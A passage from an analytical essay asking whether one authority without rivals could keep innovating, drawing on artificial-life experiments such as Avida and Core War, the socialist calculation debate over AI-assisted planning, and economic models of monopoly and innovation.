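In the runs with no requirement, every creature had an offspring whatever it did, so mutations that damaged useful behaviour could spread freely. Eventually no creature tried to plant, and many crashed into walls. A simple count of variety can mislead, since these runs reached every colour group before they stagnated.

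So Chromaria needed selection by a suitably strict threshold. Soros and colleagues argue that a threshold is better for creativity than competition because it lets through innovations that bring no immediate benefit. But someone had to set the threshold, and requiring a 95% match instead of 87.5% nearly halted evolution.

### Do limits on space bring competition back?

Chromaria has no explicit competition, but its queue of parents holds only 100 creatures. When a new one joins a full queue, the program removes the oldest, so no creature can push out another by being better. A lineage can still gain places at another's expense.

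Suppose the queue contains 50 creatures from each of two lineages, and that offspring plant successfully 60% of the time in the first lineage and 20% in the second. If every parent has one offspring, 30 join the queue from the first lineage and 10 from the second. The program then removes the 40 oldest creatures. If 20 come from each lineage, the first is left with 60 places and the second with 40.

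Something like this probably happened, because the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled during the runs that had a threshold. Chromaria therefore has no direct contests, but it does have competition in the broad sense that evolutionary biologists often use. The control runs had the same queue and still stagnated, so the queue does not explain why the standard runs kept changing.

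In Lehman and Stanley's models with limited niches, crowding works more like a lottery. An organism in a full niche loses offspring because others are already there, and having better offspring would not help. Evolvability rises because some niches are still empty, and Lehman and Stanley say they would expect no increase if every niche were full from the start. Other explanations attribute the increase to competition, but in these models it came from room to expand, which could run out.

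A society without rivals would therefore need some other source of new opportunities. One possible source appears in Chromaria, where every creature that plants itself changes where others can plant. Inventions can also create opportunities, as railways did by creating a need for accurate clocks and signalling. But an authority that restricted what people could build on one another's work would limit this source, which Chromaria's creatures depended on.

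### Hosts and parasites

The strongest experimental evidence for rivalry comes from Avida. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) let programs evolve either alone or with parasites that evolved in response to them.

Host programs obtained resources by performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest required one basic operation and the hardest, EQU, required at least five, so the number of operations measured complexity. Harder functions earned no extra resources. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

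Complexity rose slightly even without parasites. All the hosts started with the simplest function, and a host that became simpler could not reproduce, so random change could only increase complexity. With parasites, complexity rose much faster and further. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 runs with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through a run, the hosts ended up much less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, but still more complex than hosts that never had any.

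Zaman and colleagues argue that an arms race, in which hosts need ever harder functions to stay ahead of parasites, is not a sufficient explanation, because a hard function gave no general protection. A host performing EQU was as vulnerable to a parasite that performed EQU as a simple host was to a simple parasite. Hosts and parasites could have cycled between two easy functions forever.

The researchers think there was no cycling because the parasite population could still infect earlier types of host. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had abandoned, so hosts gained little protection by returning to an old function. To escape, they had to evolve a function that was new to the parasites, usually a harder one.

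Further experiments support this account. When the researchers tested hosts and parasites one mutant at a time, so that neither side had a varied population, the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. When they froze the mix of parasites or replayed the changes recorded in an earlier run, hosts became more complex than hosts alone, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them. The full effect therefore needed a varied population of rivals that kept adapting to the hosts.

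Parasites also preserved variety among the hosts. With parasites, the last common ancestor of the surviving hosts typically lived 3% of the way into the run, so separate lineages had lasted almost from the start. Without parasites, it typically lived 70% of the way in, because one lineage kept replacing the others. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

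An earlier Avida experiment gives reason for caution about what this implies for lasting novelty. It had no parasites, but 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when researchers rewarded the simpler functions that served as its building blocks. The two experiments differ in other ways, but planned rewards did about as well as rivalry. However, the researchers had to know which functions would be useful steps, while the parasites drove hosts towards EQU without anyone supplying that knowledge. This is close to Hayek's argument for competition.

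The other reason is that Avida offered only nine functions. Hosts with parasites became more complex than hosts without them, but their average complexity still levelled off, at about the same value whether they started with the simplest function or with EQU.

### Arms races in games

Many researchers have tried to use arms races to produce novelty. In Polyworld, simulated creatures with neural networks compete for food, and some evolved predatory or cooperative behaviour. By 2014, a similar world called Geb was the only artificial-life system to have passed a statistical test of unbounded evolution, which tracks how long advantageous genes persist. But Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* that the behaviours that evolve in Geb become harder to see as a run goes on. A system can therefore pass the test even if nobody can identify a succession of new inventions.

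Self-play uses a similar idea to train game-playing systems. A program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve along with it. This method helped produce systems that play backgammon, Go and the video game StarCraft II at a very high level. One laboratory controls both sides, so this is internal competition. The training also produces new strategies only within a single game and wouldn't lead a program to invent another game. POET, which develops agents together with the environments they must cope with, partly avoids this limit by generating new problems as well as new solutions.

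In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to drive an arms race in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which players write small programs, called warriors, that fight for control of a simulated computer. A warrior might scatter instructions through memory that crash any opponent that runs them, or copy itself so many times that it is hard to eliminate. The study is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to hold their place, because everything around them is evolving too.

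The method proceeds in rounds:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Ask the language model to write and modify new warriors, and test them in battle.
3. Store promising warriors with MAP-Elites, the grid method that compares designs only with similar ones. Here the grid sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered.
4. Choose the warrior that does best against all previous champions, add it to the list of champions, and repeat.

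For comparison, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people, in a single round with that program as the fixed opponent. Together, these specialists beat or tied 283 of the 294, but the average specialist beat or tied only 28%. Repeated rounds produced warriors that did well against a wider range of unfamiliar opponents, including one that beat or tied about 85% of the human programs.

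The researchers ran the full method 96 times from different starting warriors. As the rounds went on, warriors from separate runs had increasingly similar patterns of strong and weak results against the same 317 human-written opponents, while their code remained about as different as before. If rivalry generated lasting variety, the separate lineages might have diverged instead. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence with nature, where eyes evolved independently in mammals and insects through different genetic mechanisms.

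The convergence was weak and detectable only by combining many runs. Warriors with similar results may have used different tactics. Change within each run also slowed, partly because the design made each new champion a smaller share of a growing list of opponents.

Even so, the result counts against a simple link between rivalry and variety. All 96 lineages had to win at Core War, and their solutions became more alike as they improved. Rivals competing for the same prize may push one another towards the same solution.

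The arms race also worked better with a rule, set by the program's designers, that shielded unusual designs from the strongest ones. When the researchers removed this protection by replacing the grid with a single cell, so that every warrior competed for one place, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

### Hash Chemistry and the current state of the field

Most simulations offer a limited set of possibilities, so when novelty stops, it is hard to tell whether the cause was a lack of rivals or a lack of anything new to find. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) uses a family of models designed to remove that limit. In the latest version, cells of many types sit on a grid, and neighbouring occupied cells form a pattern. The program picks two patterns and scores each with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but effectively arbitrary number. It then copies the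 higher-scoring pattern over the other, with occasional mutations. Patterns can be any size, so in principle there is always a larger one that might score higher.

Competition is built into these models, so the experiments varied the kind of competition. In the basic version, any two patterns on the grid could meet, and each had its own score. A single pattern usually took over most of the space, with few variants. An earlier version without a spatial layout also lost diversity because selection was too strong.

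The researchers then made two changes. First, they let patterns compete only with others within a certain distance. Different parts of the grid could then develop differently, and patterns grew larger. Second, they made the outcome of some contests depend on the particular pair, so that A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. No pattern could then be best against everything. The number of different patterns was highest when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, patterns stayed small and simple, apparently because evolution also needs some qualities that help against every opponent.

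The benefit of local contact resembles the result from Montpellier, where partly connected groups of students found more than fully connected ones. A global contest with one standard of success produced the least variety, although it had as much competition as the other arrangements.

When Horiguchi and Sayama ran the basic version on larger grids, competition sometimes ended in near-monopoly. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, patterns typically contained two or three cells. On wider grids, in many runs, one structure grew until it covered about 65% of the space and did most of the copying. The program chose contestants by picking occupied cells at random, so a larger structure got more chances to copy itself, which helped it grow further. Small grids prevented this only because their edges cut off growing structures. When the researchers joined opposite edges to remove the boundary, 29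 of 30 runs ended with a giant structure, even on small grids.

This happened without any authority directing it, through a contest that favored size. Real organizations may also gain from size, but size brings problems that the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of managing a large firm. The finding is therefore a warning that rivalry can destroy the plurality it depends on, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

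On the small grids, the cumulative number of different patterns was still rising after 20,000 steps, but this is weak evidence of open-endedness. The researchers' other experiments used a thousand types of cell, enough for three cells in a row to form a billion combinations. A count of new combinations could rise for a very long time without anything new in kind appearing, as with the screen of random pixels.

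No artificial system has matched the biosphere's continuing novelty. Soros and Stanley wrote in 2014 that no scientist claimed that one had. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still described models with continuing open-ended evolution as difficult to devise, and suggested that the failure to produce them may reveal profound gaps in our understanding of nature. Horiguchi and Sayama also describe truly open-ended artificial systems as a goal not yet achieved.

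Researchers disagree about what simulations are missing. At a 2015 workshop that Taylor and colleagues describe, Nathaniel Virgo suggested that simulations might not need changing environments or coevolution, only a much larger range of possibilities, bigger populations, weaker selection and more computing time. David Ackley argued there that the most important steps in evolution are those in which individuals combine into larger ones, as cells did when they formed animals. In a finite world, he said, this must eventually end with a single individual that lives forever. If he is right, an evolving system of fixed size can't remain open-ended, whether or not its members compete.

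### From simulated worlds to societies

Continuing change does not always require direct contests, since Chromaria's creatures kept spreading into new colours and places for as long as the researchers ran the simulation. But rivalry can help complexity evolve, since Avida's hosts became far more complex with parasites than without. Neither result shows whether novelty can last indefinitely, because every run was short and the Avida hosts had only nine functions to find.

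Another problem in applying the results to a singleton is that the researchers already act as one in every simulated world. They can freeze the parasites, change the threshold or end the run, and nothing inside can resist them, so all the rivalry in these experiments is internal competition. This gives some support to the idea that a single authority could host a productive contest, since the parasites in Avida drove their hosts to greater complexity even though one program ran both species. But the researchers wanted to see what would happen and had no reason to protect the hosts. A government would be part of the society it governed, and might remove a rival that threatened it or people it cared about.

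Of these experiments, the one that removed Avida's parasites most resembles a divided world becoming a singleton. The hosts ended up less complex than they would otherwise have been, as Robin Hanson might expect, but complexity had been useful to them mainly for escaping parasites. A world at peace might likewise stop improving its missiles without becoming less inventive in medicine, unless much of its medical research had depended on military spending.

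People also differ from simulated organisms in ways that could change the results. An organism in Avida inherits only from its parent and cannot foresee anything, whereas an engineer can read about a rival's design, combine it with an idea from another field and abandon a project before it fails. Foresight could make rivals less necessary, because people can imagine an opponent's attack without suffering one. Copying could also reduce variety faster, because people everywhere can adopt a successful idea within weeks. No simulation discussed here includes both effects.

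## Can one agency find the knowledge that competition reveals?

Hayek thought that competition brings out knowledge nobody had beforehand, much as the parasites did in Avida. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for a century about whether an agency could obtain such knowledge without rivals. Most of the debate is about running an economy rather than invention. But a singleton that wanted to direct invention, instead of just permitting it, would face the planner's problem on a larger scale than any state has.

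### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920 with an argument about capital goods, the materials, machines and buildings that people use to make other things. Suppose a railway has to cross a river. A steel bridge would take 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of work, while a concrete one would take 200 tonnes of steel, 9,000 tonnes of concrete and 80,000 hours. Neither design uses less of everything, so the engineers need prices to work out which is cheaper. Mises argued that such prices form only when separate owners trade, so if the state owned every steelworks and quarry, planners couldn't work out which bridge was cheaper.

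The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could set the prices themselves. A planning board would announce a price for copper, and state enterprises would decide how much to buy or produce at that price. The board would raise the price if factories ordered more copper than the mines offered, and lower it if copper piled up unsold. Lange thought this trial and error would eventually lead to prices as useful as those of a market.

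Oskar Lange later came to think that computers could do the market's job directly. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

Hayek's 1945 essay on knowledge was largely a reply to Lange and his allies, and for decades many economists thought that he and Mises had settled the matter. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that the debate has revived because neither of them gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. Part of the trouble is that critics of planning make several claims at once:

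- Collecting: the planner cannot gather the knowledge, because millions of people hold it and cannot or will not pass it on.
- Computing: even with all the knowledge, the planner could not work out a plan in time to use it.
- Creating: some of the knowledge does not exist until people try things, so there is nothing to gather.

A faster computer helps only with computing, and better records help only with collecting. For open-ended innovation, creating matters most.

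### Computing the plan

In 2026 Valentin Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, repeated an estimate that a planner dividing 80,000 goods among six billion people would have to solve 480 trillion equations, one for each combination of a person and a good. He wrote that the world's leading supercomputers would need about 10.5 quintillion years to solve them.

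The figure comes from Engelhardt (2013), who assumed that planners knew everyone's preferences, had the combined power of the world's 500 fastest computers, and used Gaussian elimination, a standard exact method for solving simultaneous equations. With that method, solving ten times as many equations takes a thousand times as long.

Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, objected that this was the wrong method, and that it doesn't even apply to the problem, because nobody can receive a negative quantity of a good. He proposed approaching the answer in steps:

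1. Give everyone an equal share of every good.
2. For each good, estimate how much each person would gain from having a little more, and take the average.
3. Move the good from people who would gain less than the average to people who would gain more.
4. Repeat until another round improves the result by almost nothing.

The resulting plan only approximates the best one, but three or four rounds were enough in Cottrell's tests. He solved a problem with 10,000 goods and 10,000 people in about a minute on a desktop computer.

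Engelhardt largely accepted the correction. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, pointed out that Cottrell had treated every good separately, although a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. Once they allowed for this, the original problem took about eight minutes on the original machines. So Engelhardt abandoned the figure of 10.5 quintillion years about three years before Boboc repeated it.

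Cwik and Engelhardt then argued that the original problem was far too small. They replaced the 80,000 goods with the 373 million products listed on Amazon and counted businesses as consumers too.

| Source | Goods | Consumers | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelhardt | 80,000 | 6 billion | Top 500 of 2013 combined | 10.5 quintillion years |
| Cottrell | 80,000 | 6 billion | One petaflop | About 5 minutes |
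| Cwik and Engelhardt | 80,000 | 6 billion | Top 500 of 2013 combined | About 8 minutes |
| Cwik and Engelhardt | 373 million | 8.2 billion | One exaflop | 108,529 years |
| Cwik and Engelhardt | 59,272 | 8.2 billion | One exaflop | Just under a day |

(A petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand times more.)

The estimate of 108,529 years depends on the assumption that each product may affect the value of every other product to every person. A bat affects the value of a ball but has little effect on the value of a shower curtain. If each product interacted with only 100 others, the same calculation would give about eleven days.

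All these estimates leave out most of production. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) deals with it through linear programming, a method for finding the plan that achieves the most with limited resources. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was one of its inventors. For the best general methods at the time, Shalizi gave the number of steps as roughly proportional to

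(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and a desktop computer of 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in minutes. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, it has to set 12 billion quantities. Shalizi calculated that even if the smaller problem took only one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

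He also considered the reply that an approximate plan is good enough. In his formula the permitted error appears only inside a logarithm, so accepting an error of 1% instead of one part in a million cuts the time by only two thirds. A plan that took a thousand years to compute would still take more than three hundred.

But the formula is an upper limit for arbitrary problems, as Shalizi noted, and it applies to one family of methods. Other methods start from a rough answer and improve it through many simple steps that a large number of processors can share. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving a problem with 13.6 billion quantities this way, slightly more than in Shalizi's example. He had expected faster hardware alone to take about half a century to make a problem of that size solvable. The problem was simple for its size because each quantity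 appeared in only about three constraints on average. A real economic plan would be more entangled, since a coat needs cloth, thread, buttons, labour and machine time.

Invention poses a harder problem. Linear programming assumes that the thousandth unit costs as much to make as the first, but a new drug or piece of software costs a lot to develop and often little to copy. Shalizi wrote that no general-purpose method exists for problems with such fixed costs. He added that the theorems showing markets to be efficient fail under the same conditions, so the problem does not by itself favour markets.

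Planners already cope with fixed costs at a modest scale. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on the blog Streetwise Professor, gives the example of regional US electricity grids, where a central operator collects offers and bids and computes which power stations should run. Its author, a critic of planning, thinks this closely resembles Lange's system. But the operator gets its information from companies that compete to sell power.

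### Collecting what people know

Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the Financial Times, brought the debate to a wide audience in August 2026. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) summarizes his view as that AI makes a socialist economy possible in the twenty-first century. Sandbu mainly suggested that AI might collect economic information better than prices ever could, by predicting who wants what, who can produce it, and at what cost.

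Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) had already modelled this idea formally. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and local managers who each know the tastes of one neighbourhood. If a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, the manager should own the café, because headquarters can't use the ovens well without that knowledge. This is Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

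AI changes the result if it can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is then better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is how many times as productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of a café's productivity that the manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

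Headquarters may also lack the capacity to deal with every café. With N identical cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again 0.2. A headquarters that can handle ten of them needs a λ above about 12, while one that can handle all 100 needs a λ above only about 1.2. So in the model, AI favours centralization both by making knowledge easier to move and by letting one office use more of it.

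Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and later decided centrally what each would stock. But both companies sold to customers who could shop elsewhere, so they were learning from a market they did not control.

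The replies to Sandbu start from this point. Streetwise Professor argues that AI learns about preferences and costs from records of transactions, and that those transactions would never happen if AI allocated everything. It adds that much of the relevant knowledge is private or keeps changing. When a machine breaks or a worker finds a better way to use it, the records go out of date.

The argument about transactions is strong against a planner who abolishes all markets, but Cottrell writes that almost all socialist theorists would keep some sort of market for personal consumer goods, so a planner could still see what people buy. Capital goods would have no market, but a linear-programming plan can use a shadow price instead, which is how much more the plan would achieve with one extra unit of, say, steel. This partly answers Mises, as long as the planner has already decided what the final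 products are worth. Sensors can also report a broken machine without a transaction.

People are harder to monitor than machines, because they may not want to cooperate. Shalizi says that managers lying to planners about their resources and capacities is a serious problem with no good mathematical remedy. A singleton with thorough surveillance might collect more information than any existing state can. But a worker who finds a quicker way to do a job may keep it secret if the authority would respond by demanding more work.

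Collecting knowledge centrally can also lead people to produce less of it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because the knowledge would still be worth something to her if she fell out with headquarters. They also acknowledge that local decisions may be better in times of "turbulence, innovation or uncertainty". Open-ended innovation would always involve such conditions.

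### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Lange's board corrects its mistakes by watching for shortages and surpluses, which works only for goods that already exist. In 1930, no shortage could have shown the board that people would want mobile phones, because no shop had ever stocked one. In *The Wisdom of the Market*, the economist Peter Boettke makes the same objection to planning by AI. He argues that data about existing products cannot predict an entrepreneur who dreams up a new one.

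Recent experiments on planning mostly leave this problem out. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares a single planner with arrangements that have several decision-making centres, but every product in its test has a fixed recipe. According to the paper, the experiment does not yet give all the arrangements the same discovery problem.

An agency might try to get the missing knowledge by simulating inventions instead of building them. This can work well when the simulation includes everything that affects the result. For example, engineers can test a wing's shape on a computer because they know the equations for airflow and only need to solve them.

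The value of an invention usually depends on other inventions. The laser, first built in 1960, became far more useful after people developed optical fibres that could carry its light over long distances and discs that it could read. A planner simulating the laser's future in 1960 would have undervalued it unless the simulation included those inventions, and somebody would already have had to think of them.

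An agency with 100 technologies can simulate all 4,950 pairs to find out which are worth combining. An invention that nobody has made yet would add another 100 pairs, and the simulation includes none of them. More computing power does not help, because the invention is not on the agency's list of technologies.

The agency could let simulated inventors add items to the list. The computer would then be inventing instead of predicting what others will invent, and some of its inventions might be excellent. The inventions would still need real-world tests, because a simulation leaves out facts its builders don't know. A simulated trial of chlorofluorocarbons in 1930, for example, would have missed the damage to the ozone layer.

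Simulated customers have a similar weakness. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* points out that people may not know what they would choose until somebody offers them the choice. A model trained on past purchases might predict fairly well how many people will like a new flavour of ice cream, but it has much less relevant data for a new kind of product that nobody has bought before.

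An agency can avoid these problems by running real trials. It could open ten kinds of clinic in ten cities without knowing which would work best, much as Chinese regions tried out different policies. Hayek's point that nobody can predict the results is a reason to run many trials, but not a reason for them to have different owners. If the agency let people propose trials that its own experts thought foolish, it could learn the same facts that a market would reveal.

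### Who judges the results?

Suppose the trial shows that one of the new clinics costs twice as much as an ordinary one and that its patients recover a week sooner. Somebody still has to decide whether the faster recovery is worth the money.

A private company can usually answer such questions by looking at its profits. Shalizi thinks that planning works inside firms because making money gives them a goal that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". Profit can't serve as the goal for a planner who runs the whole economy, because the planner sets the prices that determine the profits. So the planner has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and likewise for every other pair of goods. Kantorovich avoided the question by having planners fix the proportions in advance, such as three nappies per towel, and then make as much as possible. That doesn't help with a new product, which has no established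 proportion to other goods.

Voters could decide instead, but a full plan is too complicated for anyone to read. They would have to vote on summaries, and officials would fill in the details according to their own preferences. Shalizi argues that even a plan everyone supported would disappoint people, because they misjudge what they will want. Any plan therefore needs constant feedback from users, and he knew of no proposal that would provide it as well as a market does.

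An agency could get such feedback by selling the products of its trials and continuing to make those that people buy. It would then own all the trials, while millions of customers judged them. Customers with more money would have more influence, which Shalizi and Cottrell both criticize in markets, but a planner could reduce this problem by making incomes more equal. For novelty, the number of judges probably matters more than how fairly they represent everyone, since a strange product can survive on a small group of enthusiasts.

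Customers can judge only what someone has already paid to develop. Before that stage, an inventor in a market can go from one investor to the next, whereas an inventor under a single owner may get only one decision. Suppose each funder turns down 80% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones, and judges independently of the others. Out of 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, the results would be:

| | Good ideas funded | Bad ideas funded | Share of funded ideas that are good |
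|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Ten funders, any of whom can say yes | 89 | 586 | 13% |

Ten funders find more than four times as many good ideas as one, but they also pay for more than six times as many failures. An agency could get the same results by appointing ten officials and letting any one of them approve a project. The agency would have to let them disagree with it and keep paying for the failures, even though a single official would waste a smaller share of the money.

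## Would an agency without rivals still want to innovate?

Having ten officials who can each approve a strange project helps only if their agency wants new things enough to keep funding the failures. A firm or state with rivals has an obvious reason to pay, because a competitor might otherwise overtake it. Economists have long argued about what happens without that threat, though nearly all of their work concerns firms that want profit.

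### The replacement effect

Arrow took up the question in the same 1962 paper in which he argued for public research funding. He compared how much a cheaper production method would earn for a monopolist protected from competitors and for an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist always gains less, because the new profit replaces the profit it already earns with the old method, while the outsider has no existing profit to replace. Economists call this the replacement effect.

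Suppose a monopolist earns 60 with its present process and would earn 100 with a new one that costs 50 to develop. The new process would add only 40 to its earnings, so it declines. An outsider with no existing business would earn 90 from the same invention, so it goes ahead. If the monopolist expects the outsider's success to cut its own profit to 10, developing the process first is worth 90 to it, and it pays for the research. An agency that counts everyone's gain, including what customers save, might value the invention at 130 and would develop it without any threat from a competitor.

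| Who decides | Without the invention | With it | Gain | Spends 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, no threat | 60 | 100 | 40 | No |
| Outsider | 0 | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| Monopolist, outsider about to succeed | 10 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Agency counting the whole social gain | 0 | 130 | 130 | Yes |

Arrow also showed that the gap between the outsider's incentive and the monopolist's cannot exceed the monopolist's existing profit, which is 60 here. If an invention would raise that profit to 1,000, the monopolist would gain 940 and an outsider at most 1,000, so the difference would rarely change the decision. The gap is proportionally largest for small improvements. If a competitive industry would sell twice as much as the monopolist does, a tiny cost saving is worth about twice as much to the outsider as to the monopolist.

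Competitive markets have their own bias against major inventions. In Arrow's model, an outside inventor captures the whole benefit of a moderate cost saving because customers keep paying the old price. A radical saving lowers the price, and the inventor isn't paid for what customers gain. An agency that counted the customers' gain would therefore fund some radical inventions that no firm would.

The proof covers cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product. In one of its models, a monopolist that would sell both the old and new products has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing with the old product's seller, if and only if the new product is better. The monopolist can set both prices, while the old product's seller can undercut the newcomer. Open-ended innovation depends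 more on new kinds of product than on cheaper manufacture, which weakens the replacement effect as an argument against a singleton.

### Schumpeter's large firms

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large firms with some protection from competition are the main source of innovation. Firms innovate because they expect a profit, and they have little reason to try if imitators take that profit away at once. Large firms also have the money and staff for research. *Increased Market Concentration Does Not Equal Less Innovation* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes breaking up large companies for its own sake, relies mainly on the argument about money and staff.

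Schumpeter's argument combines a claim about incentives with a claim about ability. *Innovation Ecosystems in Antitrust* (2026) argues that competition law looks almost entirely at incentives and neglects ability. Growth theorists often focus on incentives too. In the model in *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025), outsiders do all the research because of the replacement effect, and only a footnote allows for leading firms that can innovate more cheaply. Such models assume the replacement effect, so they provide no evidence for it.

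A singleton would have the means to innovate, since it could tax the whole world and employ any scientist, but Schumpeter's argument about incentives gives little reason to think it would want to. He was defending profits that last long enough to repay an inventor, and he expected newer products to destroy even dominant firms eventually. Arrow treated such temporary monopolies as closer to competition than to monopoly, because newcomers with inventions of their own could still enter. Neither economist thought permanent security would encourage invention.

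### What a threat can and cannot do

In the example, the prospect of a successful outsider was enough to change the monopolist's mind. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this kind of pre-emption in 1982 and showed that a monopolist may gain more from a patent than its challenger would, so it patents first and keeps its monopoly. In the example, the two firms' profits after the outsider enters add up to 100, which is what the monopolist could earn alone. Usually the firms would undercut each other and earn less in total. If that left the outsider with 70 instead of 90, the monopolist would still pay up to 90 to get the invention first, while the outsider would pay at most 70.

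The threat from an outsider has to be credible to make a monopolist innovate. Suppose the monopolist is sure that its own research would succeed and shut the outsider out. If it invests, it ends up with 50. If it doesn't, it keeps 60 when the outsider fails and 10 when the outsider succeeds. On average, investing is better only if the outsider's chance of success is more than one in five. A singleton that could watch every workshop might put that chance far lower.

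*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, points out that their result assumes research spending is certain to produce the invention, and questions whether it holds when success is uncertain. One reason it might not is that a monopolist that spends more on uncertain research also replaces its own profits sooner.

A rival that is only slightly behind may put little pressure on the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes earlier models in which a firm with even the smallest lead can act as a monopolist and still beat its rival to the patent. A rival therefore makes the leader hurry only if it has some way of catching up.

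Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that pre-emption depends on firms being unable to sell their patents. If they can sell them, the firm that is better at research always wins the race. This suggests that a monopolist that is bad at inventing could buy inventions, and so could a singleton.

But the price would depend on whether the inventor could compete with the monopolist instead of selling. In the example, an outsider who is free to enter the market can ask for up to 90. One who may sell only to the monopolist can get no more than the 40 that the invention adds to the monopolist's profit, which doesn't cover the research.

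### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tried to reconcile the two sides in *Competition and Innovation*, using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how low profits were as a share of sales, after deducting the cost of capital. Innovation was highest at a middling level of competition and lower on either side, forming an upside-down U.

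Citation-weighted patenting peaked where profits were about 5% of sales. The preferred estimates imply that an industry with margins of 10% would produce about 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with margins of 1% about 31% fewer.

Their explanation depends on how far apart firms are in technology. Suppose two firms are level. Under mild competition each earns 40 and a firm that pulls ahead earns 70, so innovating is worth 30. Fierce competition might cut the level firms' profits to 10 while still leaving a leader with 60, which makes innovating worth 50. For a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing, catching up is worth 40 under mild competition but only 10 under fierce competition. In the model, weak competition leaves firms level in more industries, while fierce competition leaves more industries with a leader and firms trailing behind. Extra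 competition therefore raises innovation at first and then lowers it.

Innovation can also affect competition, for example when a successful inventor drives others out, so Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from government decisions with little connection to innovation, including the Thatcher government's privatizations and the European single market. The curve barely changed. They found a similar shape using research spending instead of patents, but with far fewer observations it was not statistically significant. The patent curve comes from 354 yearly observations of industries in one country, so the location of its peak is much less certain than the 5% figure suggests.

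ITIF cites the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation to argue against breaking up concentrated industries. The curve supports that argument where competition is already fierce, but implies the opposite where firms earn comfortable profits. The British government changed how much competition whole industries faced by selling state firms and investigating monopolies, and a world authority could regulate its own industries in the same way.

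The curve provides much less evidence about the authority itself. Even the least competitive industries in the sample belonged to an economy in which many firms sold abroad and faced foreign competitors. The data don't cover a world with no outside rivals, so extending the fitted curve to one would be guesswork.

More recent figures show that the leading firms in a concentrated field are not always secure. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that the top 1% of patent holders have held a growing share of American AI patents since the early 1990s, but the share of the ten largest has slipped since about 2016. The pattern in China is similar. The paper attributes it to a growing group of leading firms that still overtake one another. Part of the rise in the top 1%'s share may be arithmetic, because the top 1% is ten firms when a thousand hold patents and fifty when five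 thousand do. The figures also can't show whether concentration raised or lowered the amount of invention, because they only describe who holds the patents.

### Bell Labs

The best-known counterexample to the replacement effect is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. In the mid-1950s the Bell System controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones, and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made over 90% of the equipment. Bell Labs produced the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954. Its staff in 1950 included four future Nobel laureates in physics.

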